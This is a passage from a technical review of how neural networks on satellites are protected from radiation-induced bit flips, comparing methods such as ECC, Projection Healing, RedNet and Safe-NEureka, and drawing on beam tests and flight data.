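| Allowed growth in error | Extension with ECC | Extension with Projection Healing |
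|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times | 2.04 times |
| 10% | 1.43 times | 2.06 times |
| 50% | 1.07 times | 1.96 times |

These figures are medians over the six tasks, compared with no protection. Part of the gain comes from the method's fault-aware training. On average, the full method had 14% less extra error than a network with fault-aware training alone, but the two were equal on the galaxy task.

The comparison also uses conditions unfavorable to ECC. A third of the simulated upsets flipped several bits, up to 256 in a row, and more flips always arrived before ECC could repair single ones. When only 10% of upsets were multi-bit, ECC's interval was a third longer than Projection Healing's. ECC also did better while fewer than 1% of bits were wrong, removing about half of the extra error, compared with a quarter for Projection Healing.

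Most satellites should stay in that range. Ma and Bloom use a rate of one upset per million bits per day for low orbit. At that rate, the error of even their most fragile network would take 1.7 years to grow by 5% without protection. A computer that can reload its weights every week has little need to extend that time. Projection Healing therefore seems most useful where memory has no ECC, reloading is rare and bursts are common.

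It also has drawbacks. The developer has to train the network from scratch, and even with intact weights, the network's error was larger than usual, by a median of 0.3%. On one task, predicting when boiling water stops cooling a hot surface, it was 11.8% larger. A typical layer needs 2 to 2.5 times as much arithmetic if its weights are repaired once every 256 runs. Ma and Bloom calculated this figure but didn't test repeated repairs.

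### Costs compared

The table includes three voted copies and NAPER, the pair of networks with a stored sum, for comparison.

| Method | Extra memory | Faults covered | Retraining | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three voted copies | 200% | Any flips, unless two copies of the same bit are wrong | No | Exact |
| NAPER | About 201% | Any flips in a layer that all hit one network or all hit the sum | A second network | Exact apart from rounding |
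| SECDED | 12.5% | One flip per word, and it detects two | No | Exact |
| SANAI's hidden check bits | None | Up to four errors per group in the version above | Apparently not, but some weights change slightly | Exact for those errors |
| Range limits | Almost none | Very large values | Usually not | None, but errors stay bounded |
| RangeGuard | None beyond the usual 6.25% in graphics memory | Up to two badly wrong 32-bit numbers per block | No | Approximate |
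| Checksums on convolutions | One or two extra filters per layer | Calculation errors, and wrong weights if prepared in advance | No | Outputs directly, weights by reloading |
| Fault-aware training | None | Flips similar to those in training | Yes | None |
| Supervising network | 0.3 to 1.1% | Wrong classifications | Only the supervising network | None, so the weights need reloading |
| Projection Healing | None permanently | Mainly flips in the top bit, including bursts | Yes, from scratch | Approximate |

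## Evidence from radiation tests and spacecraft

Engineers can test a whole computer by running it in a particle beam. The beam also hits the parts that a simulation of flipped weights ignores, such as control logic and the operating system's memory. In recent tests, these parts seem to have caused many of the errors.

### What a beam test measures

The experimenter runs the chip in the beam, counts the errors and divides by the fluence, which is the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. The result is the cross-section:

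σ = number of events / fluence

A cross-section has the units of an area. A chip with a cross-section of 10⁻⁹ cm² has errors as often as if every particle that hit one spot of that size caused an error, and no other particle did. The expected number of errors a year is the cross-section multiplied by the number of particles per square centimetre that a satellite meets in a year.

Some tests report the dose per event instead. Dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of material, and one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram. A chip that has one error per 50 rad should have two errors a year in an orbit that delivers 100 rad a year.

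Beam tests often end with only a handful of errors, which leaves the measured error rate uncertain. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, recorded seven interruptions at a fluence of 1.93 × 10¹⁰ protons per cm², which gives a cross-section of 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², so the true value could be less than half the estimate or twice as high.

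Beam tests also reveal little about how an error spreads. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that they are more realistic than simulated faults but let engineers observe only a few of the signals inside a chip.

### Failures that weight-flip simulations miss

Memon and colleagues tested a small board that combined a processor running Linux, an FPGA with a neural network accelerator, and memory without ECC. The network, a ResNet-20 using 16-bit fixed-point numbers, repeatedly classified the same ten photographs.

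The seven interruptions stopped the work altogether. Restarting a program fixed two of them, and four needed a reboot or a board reset. In the seventh case, the board repeatedly failed to boot until the operators stopped the beam and cut the power.

Another failure is more worrying because only a comparison with the right labels revealed it. After 61 correct answers, the accelerator labelled the next 39 images "bird", although none of the ten photographs shows a bird. The program kept running and the answers arrived on time. Linux logged no related error, a test of 10 MB of memory just beforehand had found nothing wrong, and the power readings were normal. A scheduled reload of the FPGA and the model then ended the observation, so nobody knows how long the fault would have lasted.

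A flipped bias in the last layer could produce a stuck answer like this, but so could a fault in the circuit, and the researchers can't distinguish the two from the records. They may also have missed some silent errors, because they have the network's answers for only 62 of the 92 blocks of images they started.

All seven interruptions and both bouts of wrong answers happened under a wide beam that covered the main chip, the memory chip and other parts of the board, and none happened under a narrower beam aimed at the main chip. This is only weak evidence that the surrounding parts matter, because the wide-beam runs came last, when the board had already absorbed a good deal of radiation.

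Faults in arithmetic circuits also differ from the single flips that most simulations inject. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports over three million simulator hours spent modelling faults in the individual logic gates of a graphics processor. Some faults turned results into NaN, infinity or zero. Of those that flipped bits in a result, most flipped more than one.

Radiation can also damage a chip permanently. Charge builds up in the insulating layers and degrades the transistors, an effect called total ionizing dose. A single particle can also cause latch-up, a short circuit that may burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Extra copies of the weights don't protect against either, though Wang and colleagues consider permanent damage relatively easy to detect.

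### Number formats and parallel circuits in a neutron beam

In *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021) exposed FPGAs running a small digit classifier to a neutron beam at Los Alamos. In about 64 hours, the chips received as many neutrons as they would in three million years at sea level. The researchers built three versions of the classifier, each with a different number format and all 95% accurate.

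This table sets the 32-bit version to 100. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Format | Logic used | Wrong outputs | Share of these that changed the predicted digit | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 100 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| 16-bit float | 60 | 78 | 18% | 14 |
| 8-bit integer | 36 | 28 | 15% | 4 |

The 8-bit version did best mainly because its circuit was smaller and had fewer sensitive configuration bits, but each of its errors was about twice as likely to change the answer as an error in the 32-bit version. Counting only wrong outputs can be misleading, because the 16-bit version had fewer of them than the 32-bit version but got twice as many digits wrong. The 8-bit circuit was also faster, and it completed over six times as many runs between errors as the 32-bit one.

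The researchers reran the image whenever an output was wrong, and the error always came back. Running the calculation three times on the same circuit and voting would therefore not have corrected any of these errors.

Libano and colleagues also compared a circuit that had one processing element per layer with one that did all of a layer's operations at once. The parallel circuit used 130 times as much logic and had 133 times the cross-section, but it was over 1,000 times as fast, so it processed over seven times as many images between errors. They conclude that accelerators should be as parallel as possible.

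That advice suits a chip that runs continuously. A satellite that takes one picture a minute doesn't need the extra speed, and the larger, parallel circuit keeps accumulating bit flips between pictures. If both circuits were reloaded equally often, the parallel one would spoil roughly 133 times as many pictures. The satellite could avoid this by reloading the circuit just before each picture. Libano and colleagues caution that larger networks may behave differently from their digit classifier.

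### Google's proton test of its TPU

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a data-centre chip for neural networks, far larger than the chips in the tests above. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the Trillium version in a beam of 67 MeV protons. The protons lost some energy passing through a heat sink and the circuit board before they reached the chip.

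The chip's high-bandwidth memory had one error that ECC couldn't correct per 44 rad, averaged over 203 events. For a low orbit that keeps the satellite in nearly constant sunlight, the researchers estimate a dose of about 150 rad a year behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium. Dividing 150 by 44 gives 3.4 uncorrectable errors per chip per year. The same calculation works for the other failures they report:

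| Event | Dose per event | Expected events per year at 150 rad |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in the TPU's results | 14.4 to 20 rad | 7.5 to 10 |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Crash from the host computer's memory | 400 rad | 0.4 |
| Crash from the host computer's processor | 450 rad | 0.3 |
| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |

With 203 events, chance makes the memory figure uncertain by about 7%, but the assumptions matter more. The calculation treats every rad as equally harmful, but the beam contained only protons, while the orbit also has heavier cosmic rays. The 150 rad is a yearly average, but errors would cluster in the South Atlantic Anomaly and during solar storms. Thinner shielding would let in more radiation. The memory errors also come from stress tests, and a neural network may use the memory less intensively.

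The beam's intensity could also bias the result. Even at its weakest, about 2 rad a minute, the beam was some 7,000 times as intense as the average in orbit. This doesn't matter if each uncorrectable error comes from a single particle, but any errors that need two separate flips in the same word should be rarer in orbit, where the memory has far more time to correct the first flip before the second occurs.

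The computer detects uncorrectable errors and can then reload the data. The silent errors are two to three times as frequent, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace them to the chip's logic and on-chip SRAM, which voted copies in main memory don't protect.

The researchers expect roughly one failure per three million inferences at one inference a second, a rate they consider probably acceptable. This estimate assumes that each error causes only one wrong answer. Their test stopped at the first significant error, so it couldn't show whether some faults would have caused a long series of wrong answers, as the "bird" fault did. They leave open how such errors would affect training, which uses many chips together. A thousand chips would have about nine uncorrectable memory errors and 20 to 29 silent errors a day.

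Permanent damage looks like a smaller problem. Five years in this orbit would give the chip about 750 rad. The memory began to behave irregularly in stress tests at 2,000 rad, and everything else worked up to the highest dose tested, 15,000 rad on a single chip.

### Safe-NEureka and its two modes

Tedeschi and colleagues designed the Safe-NEureka accelerator to protect calculations only when a task needs it. The accelerator has 16 processing elements, split into two groups of eight. In performance mode, each group works on a different part of the image. In redundancy mode, both groups do the same calculation one clock cycle apart, so that a single disturbance is less likely to corrupt both in the same way.

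A checker compares the two results before they go to memory. If they differ, the hardware discards both and repeats that small block of the calculation. As with RECON, the satellite can change modes in flight, which a processor does by writing a setting to the idle accelerator.

The ECC and the three voted copies of the controller stay on in both modes. Each 32-bit word of memory has seven check bits, which add 22% to its size, and scrubbers periodically correct errors in the memory. The ECC also covers the wires between the memory and the accelerator.

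Tedeschi and colleagues simulated 100,000 faults in the accelerator's gates for each type of layer. Without protection, 6.5 to 7.6% of faults caused a wrong result. In redundancy mode, 0.20 to 0.25% did, a reduction of about 96%. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voters or the ECC circuits. The tests didn't flip weights in the main memory, so they show how well the duplicated calculation and the voted controller work, but not how well stored weights are protected. The design is ready for manufacture, but the evidence for it comes from simulation rather than beam tests.

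On a typical convolution, performance mode is about 5% slower than the unprotected accelerator and uses 12% more energy, while redundancy mode uses about 111% more energy than the unprotected accelerator. If a satellite needed redundancy for a tenth of its calculations, it would use about 22% more energy overall, so switching between modes saves a lot of energy compared with constant redundancy. Correcting one fault by retrying lengthened a small layer's calculation by 5.9% and a larger one's by 0.5%.

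### RedNet and its early exits

RedNet takes the opposite approach. It leaves the hardware alone and changes the network so that flipped weights do less harm. Wang and colleagues first replace ReLU with a function that grows slowly and has a cut-off:

f(x) = log(x + 1) if x is between 0 and θ, and 0 otherwise

Here θ is the largest signal that the layer produces on a sample of training images. With natural logarithms, an error that raises a signal from 5 to 50 raises the output only from 1.8 to 3.9. If an error pushes the signal above θ, the output becomes zero.

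RedNet also adds small classifiers partway through the network. If one of them is confident enough, the network stops there and outputs that classifier's answer, so flips in later layers can't affect the result for that image. Flips in the first layers still affect every classifier, and the new activation function has to contain those.

Wang and colleagues ran the networks on a copy of the computer on Chaohu-1, a Chinese radar satellite launched in 2022. They then flipped bits with an emulator that locates each part of the loaded network in the memory chip, so it can flip neighbouring cells together as a particle would.

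With 500 bit flips, accuracy fell by at least 10% in over a fifth of the tests on an unprotected DenseNet-161, over a tenth of those on ResNet-50, and 4.8% of those on YOLOv5, which finds objects in images. With RedNet, accuracy never fell that much in 500 tests per task, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.6%. A 20 MB network would collect 500 flips in about a week at the rate measured on JASON-2, or in 17 years at the low-orbit estimate.

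The emulator also produced much worse failures than ordinary simulation. In one test, 100 flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 92% to 2.2%, the level of random guessing among its 45 classes. The researchers report losses of 31 to 56% from 100 separate flips and 48 to 96% when some flips came in clusters, compared with about 1% when they flipped random bits without modelling the memory. The large figures presumably describe the worst runs. Part of the gap may exist because the loaded file contains the instructions for running the network as well as its weights.

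RedNet speeds up the network because easy images exit early. With a strict confidence threshold, ResNet-50 processed 8.4% more data per second with accuracy unchanged at 94%. A looser threshold raised the gain to 16.9% but lowered accuracy to 92.4%. The main drawback is that the network must be retrained. RedNet also doesn't repair flips, so the satellite still has to reload the weights from time to time.

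### What has flown

*Robustness against SEU of an artificial neural network space application* (Assoum, Radi and colleagues, 1996) describes tests of a network for detecting whistlers, natural radio waves whose pitch changes as they travel through the charged gas around the Earth. The network ran on LNeuro, a dedicated neural processor. The researchers simulated bit flips and then exposed the hardware to heavy ions, and both tests indicated that it tolerated faults well.

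Two members of that team then took part in a flight experiment. The Microelectronics and Photonics Testbed (MPTB) went into a high-radiation orbit in November 1997 carrying 24 experiments, two of which ran a network for texture analysis. In *Evidences of SEU tolerance for digital implementations of artificial neural networks*, Velazco, Cheynet and colleagues (1999) concluded from a year of flight data that the network was naturally tolerant of faults. This is direct evidence from orbit, but networks of that period were very different from modern image classifiers and language models.

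More recent small satellites have used networks to process images. On ESA's OPS-SAT, a French project ran cloud detection on an Intel Cyclone V chip, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *CIAR Project OPS Satellites IA*. The project tested in flight how well networks trained on public data worked on real OPS-SAT images. The new camera and scenes could affect accuracy, as could radiation, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't by itself be evidence of flipped weights.

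In November 2025, the company Starcloud launched a much larger chip, a commercial graphics processor, aboard Starcloud-1. Google plans to follow its beam test with prototype missions in orbit.

A successful flight shows that a chip can work in space, but not how many bits flipped in its network or how many answers those flips changed. The detailed upset counts from orbit described so far come from other equipment, such as the memory chips on JASON-2. Data Device Corporation has also published upset data for its computers on the Gaia space telescope, and those computers corrected every error the company analysed. These counts help predict how often weights will flip. To measure the effect on accuracy, a satellite would have to log the flips in its network's weights and regularly run the network on stored images with known answers.

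### Matching protection to a mission

A designer can first estimate how many flips will occur in the weights between reloads. The upset rate should come from tests of the actual memory chip, adjusted for the orbit. At the JASON-2 rate, ten million 32-bit floating-point weights would have about 150 flips a day, including nearly five in the dangerous top exponent bits. Switching to integers, which have no exponent bits, is therefore often the easiest first step.

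How much protection the network then needs depends on the task. If it only discards cloudy pictures, a daily reload of 8-bit weights may be enough, because an occasional mistake loses only a few images. The clean copy should be stored on board because uploads can be slow. Chaohu-1's operators, for example, need two or three orbits of about 90 minutes each to upload a new network.

A network that steers the satellite needs ECC and frequent scrubbing. If the memory has no ECC, storing three copies of the weights and voting between them is practical for a small network but not for a large language model. The designer also has to protect the calculation, for example by duplicating it as Safe-NEureka does, or by using checksums if there isn't enough power for duplication. This protection matters most on large chips like the TPU, where silent errors in the logic and SRAM outnumber uncorrectable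 memory errors. An ensemble is worth its extra power mainly when the task also needs better accuracy on difficult images.

A satellite with switchable protection can use its strongest mode only in the parts of its orbit with the most radiation. It can also postpone work that isn't urgent during a solar storm.

Any of these systems can still fail silently, so the satellite should test the network's answers as well as its memory. Running two stored images with different correct labels after every 100 pictures would take about 2% more computing. This test would have exposed the "bird" fault within 100 pictures, since a stuck answer can't match both labels. If the test fails, the computer can reload the weights and the circuit, then restart the program, then reboot. A separate timer should be able to cut the power if the computer stops responding.
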